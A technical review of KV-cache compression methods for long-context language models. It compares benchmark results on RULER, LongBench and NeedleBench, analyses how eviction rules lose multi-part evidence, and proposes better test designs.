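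DefensiveKV also raises every very low score to the average of the maxima in that head, on the grounds that 32 votes are too few to prove an entry useless. A variant called Layer-DefensiveKV, which shares the budget across layers as well as heads, scored 86.4 overall and at least 98 on every task in the table.

With 40% of the cache kept, the gap between the methods was much smaller. CriticalKV averaged 84.5, and DefensiveKV averaged 89.9, almost the full-cache score. CriticalKV still scored only 54 on the lookalike codes.

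### What survives at 10%, 5% and 2%

At very small budgets, more than the lookalikes fails. These scores from Wesch and colleagues are again for Llama 3.1 8B at 16,000 tokens:

| RULER task | KVzip, 10% | KVzip, 5% | KVzip, 2% | KV2, 10% | KV2, 5% | KV2, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain needle | 100 | 94 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Needle with a code | 100 | 86 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
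| Multi-key, words and numbers | 95 | 66 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Multi-key, codes | 65 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-value | 90 | 40 | 0 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Variable tracking | 99 | 97 | 93 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Common words | 27 | 1 | 0 | 74 | 48 | 20 |
| Frequent words | 83 | 48 | 0 | 79 | 78 | 78 |
| Two-hop questions | 51 | 33 | 24 | 47 | 40 | 32 |
| All 13 | 82.4 | 58.8 | 18.8 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 64.4 |

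KVzip leads when 10% of the cache is kept but collapses at 2%, while KV2 declines slowly. In KVzip, every token of the repeated document influences what is kept, so essay sentences take up space as well as needles. This works at 10%, but at 2% the limited space is spread over fragments. KV2 uses only distinctive tokens to choose what to keep, which concentrates the space on the needles but works poorly on dense inputs.

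An experiment on shorter RULER inputs supports this account. Wesch and colleagues varied how much of the document the model reread. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best share to reread was 10% of the tokens for a 2% budget, 50% for a 5% budget, and 100% for a 10% budget.

When there are four numbers in an essay, KV2 still finds about 98% of them at a 2% budget. KeyDiff finds at least 96% at a 5% budget but only 80% to 86% at 2%, though at 2% it still finds the needle every time when there is only one. KVzip loses more of them at 5%, where it scores 94 on one needle, 69 on four numbers for four different words, and 40 on four numbers for the same word (the multi-value task). All three scores are averages per number, so they would be about the same if the needles were equally likely to survive. The four sentences in the multi-value task differ only in their numbers, and a rule that saves space on repeated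 text may treat them as copies.

**Variable tracking.** It survives almost everything, but its filler is the easiest to compress, and a model can pass it without following the chain.

The common-words task fails long before the frequent-words task, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a list has 1,300 rare words that occur three times each and ten answers that occur 30 times each, and compression keeps a random tenth of the entries. Answers are left with three copies on average, but about 36 rare words still have two or three copies and about two of the ten answers have one or none, so the model can no longer reliably tell the two groups apart. In the frequent-words task, a text of 4,000 words contains the fourth-ranked word 152 times and the fifth-ranked word 97 times. After the same loss, about 15 and 10 copies remain, and the two words are still in the right order about seven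 times in eight.

**Questions about documents.** Scores fall gradually as the cache shrinks, then level off. With only 0.5% of the cache, the three methods with results on Llama scored between 21 and 29 on two-hop questions, so about 25 points seem to come from guessing and what the model remembers from training. Of the points the documents add above that, KVzip keeps about 81% with 10% of the cache, and KV2 keeps about 21% with 2%, although KV2's raw score of 32 is more than half of the full cache's 57.

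The budgets in these tests limit how many cache entries the model may use, but do not yet save memory. When KV2 or KVzip deletes entries, KVPress hides them from the model but keeps them in memory. At 124,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's cache therefore still takes 15.1 GiB. Keeping only 2% of it would take 0.3 GiB, but someone would first have to write software to remove the rest.

### Compressing every token a little

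EchoKV keeps every token in the cache but drops some of the numbers in each key and value. A small trained network rebuilds them from the numbers that remain and from a nearby layer whose cache is complete. Ji and colleagues compared it with three other methods that shorten the stored lists of numbers. Palu and CommonKV store approximate versions of the keys and values, and ThinK shortens only the keys. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with half of the cache kept (60% for ThinK). The RULER inputs are 32,000 tokens long.

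| | Full cache | EchoKV | CommonKV | Palu | ThinK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle | 100 | 100 | 94 | 98 | 2 |
| Multi-key, codes | 99 | 94 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Multi-value | 99 | 90 | 87 | 73 | 2 |
| Variable tracking | 99 | 87 | 80 | 86 | 1 |
| Common words | 18 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Two-hop questions | 54 | 52 | 50 | 38 | 40 |
| RULER, all 13 | 87.6 | 83.5 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 12.4 |
| LongBench, 16 datasets | 49.9 | 48.5 | 46.3 | 31.3 | 41.4 |

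EchoKV lowers the variable tracking score by 12 points even with the cache at half its full size, whereas eviction hardly changed it. Eviction keeps the five assignment lines exactly as they were and deletes the filler around them. EchoKV slightly alters everything, and a small error in any of the five lines can matter. The score on lookalike codes, which drops first under most eviction methods, falls by only 5 points with EchoKV.

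That last result depends on the model. On Mistral 7B, EchoKV's score for lookalike codes fell from 57 to 19 and its RULER average from 82.7 to 69.1. On Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters, the score for lookalike codes did not fall, and the average fell only from 93.7 to 90.5. CommonKV also scored lowest on Mistral 7B, at 36.9, compared with 89.7 on Mistral-Small. A method that works well on one small model may do badly on another of the same size.

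### What LongBench notices

On LongBench, some datasets barely react to compression of any kind. Feng and colleagues include StreamingLLM, a rule that keeps only the first four tokens and the most recent ones, alongside the more careful methods. These are scores for Llama 3.1 8B with 20% of the cache:

| Dataset | Full cache | StreamingLLM | CriticalKV | DefensiveKV | Layer-DefensiveKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
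| HotpotQA | 57.6 | 39.4 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 48.9 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 44.1 |
| MuSiQue | 32.6 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 27.0 |
| MultiFieldQA-en | 55.8 | 23.9 | 35.0 | 46.2 | 52.9 |
| GovReport | 34.4 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| TriviaQA | 92.4 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| PassageRetrieval-en | 99.5 | 29.5 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 |
| LCC (code) | 63.4 | 65.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
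| All 16 | 49.2 | 34.7 | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.0 |

StreamingLLM discards four fifths of the text regardless of its content, yet it almost matches the full cache on TriviaQA, beats it on code completion, where the most recent lines matter most, and keeps four fifths of its score on GovReport. Passage retrieval, MultiFieldQA and the multi-document questions can separate careful methods from crude ones, but these three datasets cannot.

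A method can keep most of its average score and still lose much more on the hardest of those questions. On Llama, Layer-DefensiveKV kept 98% of the full-cache average but only 83% of the MuSiQue score. That loss may be partly noise, because MuSiQue has only 200 questions and the same method lost nothing on it with Qwen2.5-32B. The MuSiQue score is still the most relevant one for somebody who needs to combine evidence from several documents.

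Feng and colleagues tested a 40% budget combined with 4-bit storage. Eviction alone left the LongBench average unchanged at 49.2, and adding quantization lowered it to 48.6.

In KV2's results at a 2% cache budget, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.6 on LongBench with KV2 and 24.2 with KeyDiff, the next best method, compared with 49.3 with the full cache. KV2 kept much more of the evidence for HotpotQA than KeyDiff did, scoring 43.1 against 26.1, with the full cache at 56.0. But its MuSiQue score was less than half the full-cache score, at 14.9 against 31.3. Compression again barely changed the TriviaQA score, which was 91.3 with KeyDiff and 91.6 with the full cache.

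### When the two benchmarks rank methods differently

RULER and LongBench usually rank two methods the same way when one is much better than the other. DefensiveKV beats CriticalKV and Layer-DefensiveKV beats DefensiveKV on both benchmarks. KV2 beats KeyDiff and KVzip on both at budgets of 2% and 5%. EchoKV comes first on both in the table above.

They agree much less about the methods in the middle. Liu and colleagues tested CORE and seven rivals on both benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B and removing 75% of the cache:

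| Method | RULER, 16,000 tokens | Rank | LongBench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 75.0 | 1 | 46.2 | 1 |
| KeyDiff | 74.8 | 2 | 42.4 | 4 |
| IndexMem | 72.2 | 3 | 42.5 | 3 |
| CAPKV | 67.7 | 4 | 40.3 | 8 |
| Expected Attention | 66.3 | 5 | 43.9 | 2 |
| MomentKV | 55.7 | 6 | 41.0 | 7 |
| PyramidKV | 49.0 | 7 | 41.7 | 6 |
| SnapKV | 48.6 | 8 | 42.0 | 5 |

The two sets of ranks have a correlation of 0.52, or 0.29 without CORE, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The seven rivals' scores span 26 points on RULER and fewer than 4 on LongBench, so small changes can reorder them on LongBench. Most of Expected Attention's lead over SnapKV on LongBench comes from one dataset, TREC. TREC also explains why CORE's average came so close to the full cache's 46.2. CORE gained 26 points on TREC, and without it CORE averages 45.6 and the full cache 47.4.

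The two benchmarks differ most on ThinK, which kept 83% of the LongBench average but 14% of the RULER average. RULER's needle tasks require copying a string of digits exactly, and ThinK got almost none of them right. LongBench mostly asks for names, phrases and summaries, which a model can often produce from a damaged cache and its own knowledge. ThinK also kept most of its score on RULER's two question-answering tasks, where the answers are phrases too. So although RULER's repetitive filler makes it easy to compress, its exact answers make it harder than LongBench for methods that make the cached values less accurate.

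At a 10% budget, KVzip leads on RULER by 82.4 to 75.7, and KV2 leads on LongBench by 43.6 to 41.3, a margin Wesch's team calls inconclusive. Both leads depend on a few tasks. Without the two multi-key tasks that consist only of needles, KV2 would lead on RULER by 86.8 to 82.8. Without passage retrieval, where KV2 scored 99 and KVzip 61, KV2 would average 39.9 on LongBench and KVzip 40.0. The benchmarks mainly show that KVzip is better at telling similar items apart, while KV2 is better at matching a summary to its passage.

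LongBench averages from different papers are not comparable, even for the same model and the same 16 datasets. Llama 3.1 8B with its full cache averaged 49.9 in Ji and colleagues' tests, 46.2 in those by Liu's team and 40.0 in *ReST-KV* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Most of the difference between the first two comes from TREC, where the scores were 73 and 29. *ReST-KV* reports 16.6 on HotpotQA, while the other two report 56 to 60. Its Mistral 7B scores look normal, so its Llama set-up probably had a fault or produced wordier answers. When the full-cache score is already this low, a small drop, such as from 16.6 to 14, is weak evidence that a compression method does little damage.

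### Longer inputs

ReST-KV scores an entry by how much the output of attention would change without it. If $a$ is the share of attention the entry receives, $v$ its value and $o$ the full output, then deleting the entry and rescaling the rest gives $(o - av)/(1-a)$. The size of the change is

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,\lVert o - v \rVert$$

SnapKV uses only the attention $a$ to choose which entries to keep, but an entry that receives a lot of attention can still be safe to delete if its value is close to what the other entries already supply.

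An and colleagues tested the method on 11 of RULER's 13 tasks at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The full-cache average at 4,000 tokens was above 99, so the two omitted tasks were probably the question-answering ones. Every method kept 1,024 entries per layer, so the fraction of the cache kept shrank as the input grew.

| Input length | Share kept | Full cache | SnapKV | ReST-KV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
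| 4,000 | 25% | 99.3 | 83.6 | 94.0 |
| 16,000 | 6.3% | 98.6 | 71.1 | 84.1 |
| 32,000 | 3.1% | 94.9 | 67.0 | 81.9 |
| 128,000 | 0.8% | 79.3 | 48.0 | 68.3 |

ReST-KV scored about 85% as high as the full cache at both 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, although the share of the cache it retained was eight times smaller at 128,000. Across all lengths, it beat SnapKV by 15 points on RULER, but it led the best rival on LongBench by at most 2.6 points.

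SnapKV scored 71 in the tests by An's team with 6% of the cache, but 49 in the CORE paper with 25%, on the same model and context length. The different task lists explain only a little of this gap. The more likely reason is that the question was already in the prompt when An's team compressed the cache, so SnapKV could keep the needle needed to answer it. The model may also have worked out the start of its answer before SnapKV deleted anything.

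EchoKV's results suggest that a test at 32,000 tokens can miss damage at greater lengths. With half of the cache, Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.1 points on RULER at 32,000 tokens and 4.5 at 64,000. At 128,000 tokens, the length of the warehouse file, it lost 12.9 points, scoring 62.5 against the full cache's 75.5.

Wesch and colleagues also tested inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, using a tenth of ∞Bench. With the full cache, their models scored 60 to 64 on a task that asks for one value in a long list of key–value pairs. With only 2% to 10% of the cache kept, no method scored above 8. Finding a passkey in repeated filler was still easy at the same lengths.

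To test real documents, Liu and colleagues used the 203 LongBench v2 questions with prompts between about 33,000 and 131,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B answered 32.0% of them correctly with its full cache. CORE scored 31.0% with a budget of 2,000 tokens and 32.0% with 4,000 or 8,000, while the other methods scored between 24.6% and 27.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the other methods lost almost all the benefit of the documents. But the full cache answered only about 14 more questions correctly than guessing would, and CORE's lead over the next best method was 9 or 10 questions.

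## Testing whether separate pieces of evidence survive together

With a quarter of the cache, CORE returned 75% of the numbers in RULER's multi-value task. This is an average per number, so it doesn't show how many answers included all four numbers.

Branched evidence is especially at risk because the parts of a question compete for space in the cache. Most eviction rules that use the question give each cache entry a single score, which pools the attention from all the words they consider, and keep the entries with the highest scores. These rules don't reserve space for each part of the question.

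### One score for a question with four parts

Suppose the investigator asks which firms supplied the warehouse's alarm, locks, sprinklers and fire doors. The case file names each supplier once. It also contains a log of alarm tests and a report on an alarm fault, which attract attention from the word "alarm" but don't name the alarm's supplier. The attention figures below are invented.

| Passage | Attention | Which part of the question it comes from | Needed for the answer |
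|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm supplier | 0.45 | Alarm | Yes |
| Lock supplier | 0.35 | Locks | Yes |
| Alarm test log | 0.30 | Alarm | No |
| Alarm fault report | 0.25 | Alarm | No |
| Sprinkler supplier | 0.20 | Sprinklers | Yes |
| Fire-door supplier | 0.15 | Fire doors | Yes |

A pooled rule takes passages from the top of this list. A per-part rule takes the best passage for each part before it takes a second one for any part. The two rules keep this many of the four facts:

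| Room in the cache | Pooled rule | Per-part rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 passages | 2 | 3 |
| 4 passages | 2 | 4 |
| 5 passages | 3 | 4 |
| 6 passages | 4 | 4 |

With room for three passages, neither rule can keep all four facts. A grader who gives partial credit awards one rule 50% and the other 75%, while a strict grader gives both zero. With room for four, the per-part rule keeps all four facts, but the pooled rule uses the extra place for the alarm fault report. The pooled rule needs room for six passages to keep all four facts.

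Replacing the sum with a maximum, as DefensiveKV does with its 32 scores, wouldn't help here. Each passage gets attention from only one part of the question, so its sum and its maximum are the same.

Per-part scoring can lose evidence when a part is too broad. If the investigator also wanted to know whether the alarm had ever failed, but the rule treated "alarm" as one part, the rule would drop the fault report too early. Per-part scoring also requires the parts to be known in advance, so it can't work when the question arrives after compression.

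### Three stages at which evidence gets lost

*When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* distinguishes three kinds of failure, which correspond to three steps in an eviction rule. Most entries score so high or so low that any sensible rule makes the same decision about them, so the entries near the cut-off decide the result. When Zhang and colleagues exchanged only those entries between a poor rule and a better one, they recovered most of the difference in score, but exchanging the same number of entries at random did not.

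The first step is to predict which cache entries the model will attend to while answering, based on its attention while reading the prompt. H2O adds up all the attention each entry has received. This favours early text, because in an 8,000-token prompt, 8,000 tokens can attend to the first entry and only one to the last. Dividing by the number of tokens that could have attended to each entry corrects this, but can favour recent text instead. SnapKV counts only attention from the end of the prompt, which better predicts what the model will attend to when it answers.

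This step made the largest difference in the tests. At a 5% budget on LongBench, three small models averaged 7.2 with summed attention, 25.8 after the correction for position, and 33.2 when only the end of the prompt counted. They averaged 35.6 with the full cache.

Pooling across attention heads can also hide evidence at this step. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which only a few heads attend to the needle. If 2 of 32 heads do, and all 32 attend slightly to an irrelevant passage, summing attention across the heads makes the needle's advantage 16 times smaller than it is within those two heads. If the irrelevant attention varies randomly from head to head, the advantage shrinks only about threefold.

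The second step is to judge whether deleting an entry would change the output. Zhang and colleagues square ReST-KV's formula and apply it to blocks of neighbouring tokens, using each block's total attention and the weighted average of its values. If two blocks each receive 20% of the attention, but one has values ten times as far from the output, that block scores 100 times as high. Replacing SnapKV's score with this one raised its LongBench results by only about 0.2 points on average.

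The third step fits the ranking into the budget, and it can break up evidence that is useful only as a whole. Zhang and colleagues define the loss at this step as the share of attention that would have gone to the deleted entries. That measure can't detect the problem in the supplier example. The six passages receive 1.70 units of attention. With room for three, the pooled rule keeps 1.10 and loses 35%, while the per-part rule keeps 1.00 and loses 41%. The pooled rule looks better although it keeps fewer of the needed facts. It always will, because keeping the highest scores minimizes this loss. Computing the loss separately for each part would reveal the problem, since the pooled rule loses all the attention from "sprinklers" and "fire doors".

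They also tested whether the third step fails because it wastes space. A rule that keeps whole blocks can't use the last few tokens of its budget, and the unused space averaged 9 to 12 tokens, depending on the model. Filling it with single tokens raised scores by 0.12 points on average, and the median change was zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining error comes from how the rule breaks up related evidence. The test rules out wasted space as the cause, but it doesn't directly measure whether evidence was broken up, and a dozen extra tokens would rarely be enough to restore a missing sentence.

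### The test with four needles

Their most direct test of branched evidence uses NeedleBench's several-needle task with four needles in 32,000 tokens, a 10% budget, and 8 samples for each of three models. They compared the full cache, SnapKV, and two versions of their own score. The "pooled" version counts attention from the last tokens of the prompt, while the "question-routed" version finds the question and counts attention from its words.

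The table gives the paper's "slot-set exact" score, followed in brackets by the exact-hit rate, which also depends on the answer's format.

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | Pooled | Question-routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 (37.5) | 62.5 (25.0) | 66.7 (37.5) | 75.0 (50.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 (75.0) | 66.7 (50.0) | 50.0 (37.5) | 75.0 (62.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 (0) | 54.2 (0) | 41.7 (0) | 66.7 (50.0) |
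| Average | 95.8 (37.5) | 61.1 (25.0) | 52.8 (25.0) | 72.2 (54.2) |

Question-routed scoring beat both SnapKV and the pooled version on every model and on both measures. The four needle sentences, at about 15 tokens each, total about 60 tokens, or 2% of the 3,200 that a 10% budget allows. They would easily have fitted, so the compressed models lost evidence because the scoring rules ranked it too low.

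But the experiment did not compare pooled with per-part scoring, because the question-routed version also adds everything into one score and keeps the highest-scoring blocks. It changes only which tokens' attention counts, which is part of the first of the three steps. The result therefore suggests that the end of the prompt was a poor guide to what the model would need. A four-part question may not fit in a short window at the end of the prompt, and formatting instructions after the question can take up part of that window.

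The "slot-set exact" score is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't define it. It can't be the percentage of samples in which the model returned all four needles, since 8 samples allow only multiples of 12.5, and the table contains 66.7 and 54.2. Those numbers also don't fit equal credit for each of four needles, which would give multiples of 3.125. Every value fits a whole number of twenty-fourths, as if each sample could earn credit in thirds. A score of 72.2 therefore doesn't mean that the model returned a complete answer 72.2% of the time.

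If the scores count thirds of an answer, the full cache earned 69 out of 72 over the three models, question-routed scoring 52, SnapKV 44 and pooled scoring 38. Question-routed scoring then leads SnapKV by less than three complete answers.

Exact hits are easier to interpret, but one answer moves a model's score by 12.5 points, and the full cache averaged only 37.5. Mistral 7B had no exact hits with its full cache but scored 87.5 on the other measure, so it probably found most of the facts and gave them in the wrong form. With question-routed scoring, it had four exact hits. Across the other two models, question-routed scoring and the full cache each had 9 hits out of 16, while SnapKV and pooled scoring each had 6. The apparent advantage of question-routed scoring over the full cache therefore comes entirely from Mistral, and more likely reflects the format of the answers than better memory.

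### The theoretical case against pooling

Zhang and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem. It assumes that a model answering a question with $n$ parts looks for $n$ clearly different things, and asks how well one pooled description can stand in for all of them. If the parts are equally likely, the distance between the pooled description and the real look-ups, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

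$$1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{n}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small share of look-ups that stray outside their own part. With four parts and no straying, the distance is at least 0.75. Two separate descriptions lower the limit to 0.5, and four remove it.

The theorem compares the descriptions part by part, so it requires the right description for each part when the model looks for it. Without that requirement, as the paper notes, a single pooled description can match the overall mixture of look-ups exactly. A cache doesn't have to meet the requirement, because it can hold the entries for all four parts at once. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a pooled rule must lose evidence, and Zhang and colleagues say it sets no ceiling on scores. In the supplier example, the loss came from ranking all the passages in one list.

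The paper also proposes a score that treats the parts separately. If $D_m$ is a block's score for part $m$, and $\tau$ is a setting, the combined score is

$$\tau \log \sum_{m} e^{D_m/\tau}$$

With a small $\tau$, this is close to the maximum of the $D_m$, so it would not change the order of the six passages in the supplier example. Zhang and colleagues report no results for it on the four-needle task.

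### The RULER check asks for one needle

Zhang and colleagues support the NeedleBench result with five RULER tasks at 8,000 tokens. They have three scores for each task and model, but the saved file doesn't record which method each score is for. Some are negative, so the scores must be differences between methods. The differences run from 0.40 to 0.92 on the task labelled "niah_multikey_2" and from −0.02 to 0 on the single-needle task. Without the multi-key task, the averages across the remaining tasks shrink to between −0.04 and 0.08.

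The paper calls it a "two-key" task and says that a model must keep both needles to answer correctly. But the label probably refers to the second of RULER's three multi-key settings, in which the whole input consists of words paired with numbers and the model returns one number. Hsieh and colleagues' short example of a multi-key task does have two needles, but even there the question asks for only one of them.

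Unless Zhang and colleagues changed the standard settings, the large differences come from having to tell one needle apart from thousands of tokens of lookalikes. Difficulty doing this is a real weakness of eviction, but it doesn't show whether eviction keeps several facts together. The multi-value and multi-query tasks would test this, but they are not among the five tasks.

In the paper, three small models lost a good deal of their ability to find several facts at a 10% budget, and counting attention from the question probably reduced the loss. The paper doesn't establish that scoring each part separately would do better.

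### Methods that aim to keep linked evidence

Tian, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place*, present a method called GraceKV that looks for evidence the question doesn't point to directly. It works in two hops:

1. GraceKV measures how much attention each token receives from the end of the question and the end of the prompt. The tokens that together receive 90% of it, up to a maximum of 64, become the starting points.
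2. It finds the earlier tokens that those starting points attended to while the model was reading.
3. It repeats the step from the newly found tokens, and gives the second hop half the weight of the first.
4. Each token's value is 70% its direct attention and 30% its score from the hops.

A token with 0.1% of the direct attention and 2% of the hop score gets $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.67\%$. It ranks above a token with 0.5% of the direct attention and none of the hop score, which gets 0.35%.

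The hops run only backwards, because a token can attend only to text before it. In the warehouse file, the question about the van leads to the number plate on page 31. From there the hops can't reach the registration record on page 140 or the director on page 266. GraceKV would reach those pages only if the question's own words attended to them, which may happen in later layers, after the model has started to link the facts. If the file gave the facts in the opposite order, two hops could follow the whole chain.

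The hops don't help with branched evidence, in which no fact leads to another, but another part of GraceKV might. It divides the text into stretches of about 64 tokens and can store either one averaged entry for a stretch or a finer copy that uses more entries. GraceKV can then keep a rough trace of a passage that receives little attention, using one entry per head. A rough trace is unlikely to preserve a name or a number, so GraceKV also keeps some high-value tokens exactly, and these count toward the same budget.

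Tian and colleagues tested GraceKV on Qwen2.5-7B with the question visible. On LongBench's multi-document questions, the full cache scored 29.9. At 64× compression, GraceKV scored 27.1 and the next best method, ChunkKV, scored 25.9. On a RULER task with several targets, the full cache found 87.0% of them. At the smallest budget, 512 entries, GraceKV found 76.5%, ChunkKV 75.5% and SnapKV 75.0%, while three methods that summed attention or merged entries found none.

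Like CORE's 75%, these averages don't show how many answers were complete. The same test couldn't distinguish the better methods on Llama 3.1 8B, where SnapKV and GraceKV both scored between 94 and 97 at every budget, slightly above the full cache's 93.5.

The evidence that the hops themselves help is weak. Tian and colleagues removed them and reran the tests on single-document questions and summaries, but not on multi-document questions, where the hops are most likely to help. Removing them changed Qwen2.5-7B's summary score by no more than 0.02 points. Llama 3.1 8B's summary score fell by 0.77 points at 8× compression and rose by 0.03 at 64×. The paper also reports stable results over a broad range of settings, including the weight on the hops, which would be surprising if the hops mattered much.

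According to Zhang and colleagues, GraphKV, a method from 2025, links similar tokens in a graph and re-ranks them to avoid keeping redundant ones. They present it as a remedy for poor coverage of several targets but report no results for it. In the supplier example, a penalty for redundancy could lower the ranking of the alarm log and the fault report if they resembled the passage about the alarm supplier. The same penalty might hurt performance on RULER's multi-value task, where the needles are nearly identical. Such a method therefore needs a test with both kinds of evidence.

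### A test that varies the number of parts

The existing benchmarks contain nearly everything a better test needs. The main change is to vary the number of pieces of evidence while keeping the input length and compression budget fixed.

| Component | What the tester varies | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, multi-query | The question asks for 1, 2, 4 or 8 of eight words | Whether separate facts compete for space |
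| RULER, multi-value | 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the eight needles share the word in the question | Whether near-identical facts survive as separate ones |
| NeedleBench, several needles | The number of invented facts in the question | Whether the result also holds for ordinary sentences |
| NeedleBench, family facts | The number of facts, from 2 to 5 | Whether the model can link what it kept |
| MuSiQue | The number of hops | Whether the result also holds for real text |

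The tester might use a 32,000-token input and a 10% budget, as Zhang and colleagues did. In the multi-query task, every input contains all eight needles and only the question changes, so making the question harder doesn't change the text. Eight needles of about 20 tokens each take up 160 tokens, or 5% of the 3,200-token budget, so a rule that ranks them properly has plenty of room to keep them all.

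A question that names eight words may not fit in the last 32 tokens, which SnapKV uses for scoring. The multi-value question stays the same length because it names only one word, no matter how many numbers belong to it. If a method fails on eight queries but not on eight values, the length of the question is a likely cause. The tester can check this by giving SnapKV a longer window.

For each number of parts, the tester should report the share of parts found, the share of complete answers, and the number of wrong extra answers. *NeedleBench* needs rescoring for this, because its published formula gives full marks for any one keyword. The full-cache model has to answer the same questions, because Yu and colleagues found that even uncompressed models return incomplete lists when there are many items to find.

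If the compressed model finds 95% of the parts when the question has one and 94% when it has eight, the parts aren't competing. If its share falls much faster than the full cache's as parts are added, they probably are. The share of complete answers helps show how the losses are distributed. If a model finds 75% of the parts on four-part questions, independent losses would make about 32% of its answers complete. A much higher figure means that losses cluster in certain inputs, perhaps the hardest ones. A much lower figure means that most answers lose one part, as they would if a rule regularly kept some parts at the expense of another. Recording which part went missing, and where it stood in the question and the text, would help explain why.

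A further test can compare pooled and per-part scoring directly, which Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not do. For a question about four words, the per-part run has SnapKV score the document four times, each time with a question about one word, and keep the highest-scoring 2.5% of entries from each pass, which together make up at most 10% of the cache. The pooled run scores the document once, with the question about all four words, and keeps the highest-scoring 10%. In both runs, the model then answers the question about all four words. The document's entries don't depend on a question that comes after it, so the model has to read the document only once. If the per-part run gives many more complete answers, pooling was the problem. If the results are similar, the tester should look for the fault in the scores themselves.

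The family facts can be used to compare following a chain with recalling separate facts from the same text. With five facts planted, one question asks for Nina's earliest ancestor, and another asks for a parent of each of five named people. Both require all five facts, but the first names only Nina. A query-agnostic method such as KVzip gives both questions the same cache, so if the model can list the parents but can't name the ancestor, the facts survived and the model failed to link them. With a query-aware method, the same result could also mean that the method deleted facts about people the ancestor question doesn't mention.

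A model could also answer the ancestor question correctly by guessing. Requiring it to name every ancestor in order, from Nina upwards, would nearly eliminate lucky guesses.

MuSiQue provides multi-hop questions based on real text. The tester can add other paragraphs around the supporting ones, as RULER does with HotpotQA, until the input reaches 32,000 tokens, and report scores separately for each number of hops. 100-LongBench drops questions that the model can answer without the documents, but this filter still keeps questions for which the model already knows the answer to one hop. Asking about each hop separately without the documents would identify those questions too.

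## Deciding whether a drop or a gain is real

A model can score higher with a compressed cache than with the full one, even though the compressed cache holds less information. Zhang and colleagues, who divided eviction failures into three steps, ran SnapKV on 16 LongBench tasks with three small models at budgets of 5% and 10%, using 100 questions for each of the 96 combinations. On average SnapKV scored 1.79 points below the full cache, but it scored above it in 23 combinations. These were 9 of the 18 few-shot combinations, 8 of the 12 code ones, and 6 of the other 66.

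Chance explains part of this. On the few-shot and code tasks that barely react to compression, the compressed model would come out ahead about half the time by chance, and 9 out of 18 is half.

The largest gains need another explanation. On TREC, a few-shot task of sorting questions by type, Mistral 7B scored 20 points higher with SnapKV at a 2% budget than with its full cache, 17 points higher at 5%, and 5 to 6 points higher at 10% and 15%. TREC inputs consist of hundreds of worked examples, and Jégou and Jeblick suggest that too many examples can lower accuracy. In their tests, most of Expected Attention's lead over the full cache on LongBench came from TREC.

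The effect also depends on the model. On TREC, PyramidKV, which gives some layers more of the cache budget than others, scored 29 points higher than the full cache with Mistral 7B but 13 points lower with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Where a gain can come from

*PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes up for what compression removed from the cache by adding a correction, computed from the document, to the model's weights. On two tasks in SCBench, a set of long-input tasks, compression raised scores even without the correction. One was a multi-hop retrieval task with a lot of distracting text. The other gave the model many worked examples, and the model did best with none of them in the cache, better even than with the full cache. Lee and colleagues reported these two tasks separately because they could not tell the effect of their correction from the effect of compression.

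They suggest that compression removed distractions from the first task and that the model could solve much of the second without the examples. A change in the form of the answers can also raise a score, as it probably did when Mistral 7B gained exact hits on the several-needle test. Each cause has its own control:

| Possible cause | Control | Sign that it explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory | Ask the question alone, without the documents | This run scores as high as the compressed one |
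| The input contains fewer distractions | Delete irrelevant passages from the text and use the full cache | The full cache gains about as much |
| The answers fit the grader better | Regrade the saved answers for meaning | The gain shrinks or disappears |

The question-alone run should come first, because it takes the least compute and can make the other runs unnecessary. If the model does best without any examples, no score on that task can show whether the cache kept them. With PatchKV, the tester also has to remove the correction from the weights, because emptying the cache doesn't withhold the document. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the corrected model reached up to 73% of its full-cache accuracy with an empty cache.

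A gain from fewer distractions can hide a loss of evidence. Suppose compression fixes 12 answers out of 100 by deleting distracting text and spoils 7 by deleting facts the model needed. The score rises by 5 points, but comparing the runs with and without compression question by question reveals the 7 lost answers.

### References with little to lose

A small drop means little if the full-cache model was already failing. Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, hid a code in each of 63 texts of 800 to 3,000 words and tested Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. With the full cache, the model's F1 score was 0.117 out of 1. It averaged 0.35 on codes near the beginning and zero on the rest, which made up two thirds of the test. With the best eviction rule, it scored 0.035. The drop was only 0.08, but that is 70% of the full-cache score.

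Garcia's tests at 64,000 tokens include a strong reference and two weak ones. All three models kept 4,096 entries, or 6.3% of the cache. The last column shows results for a simple rule that protects the beginning and end of the prompt and otherwise deletes the least recently used entries.

| Model | Full cache | Ada-KV | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.273 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
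| Phi-4-mini | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

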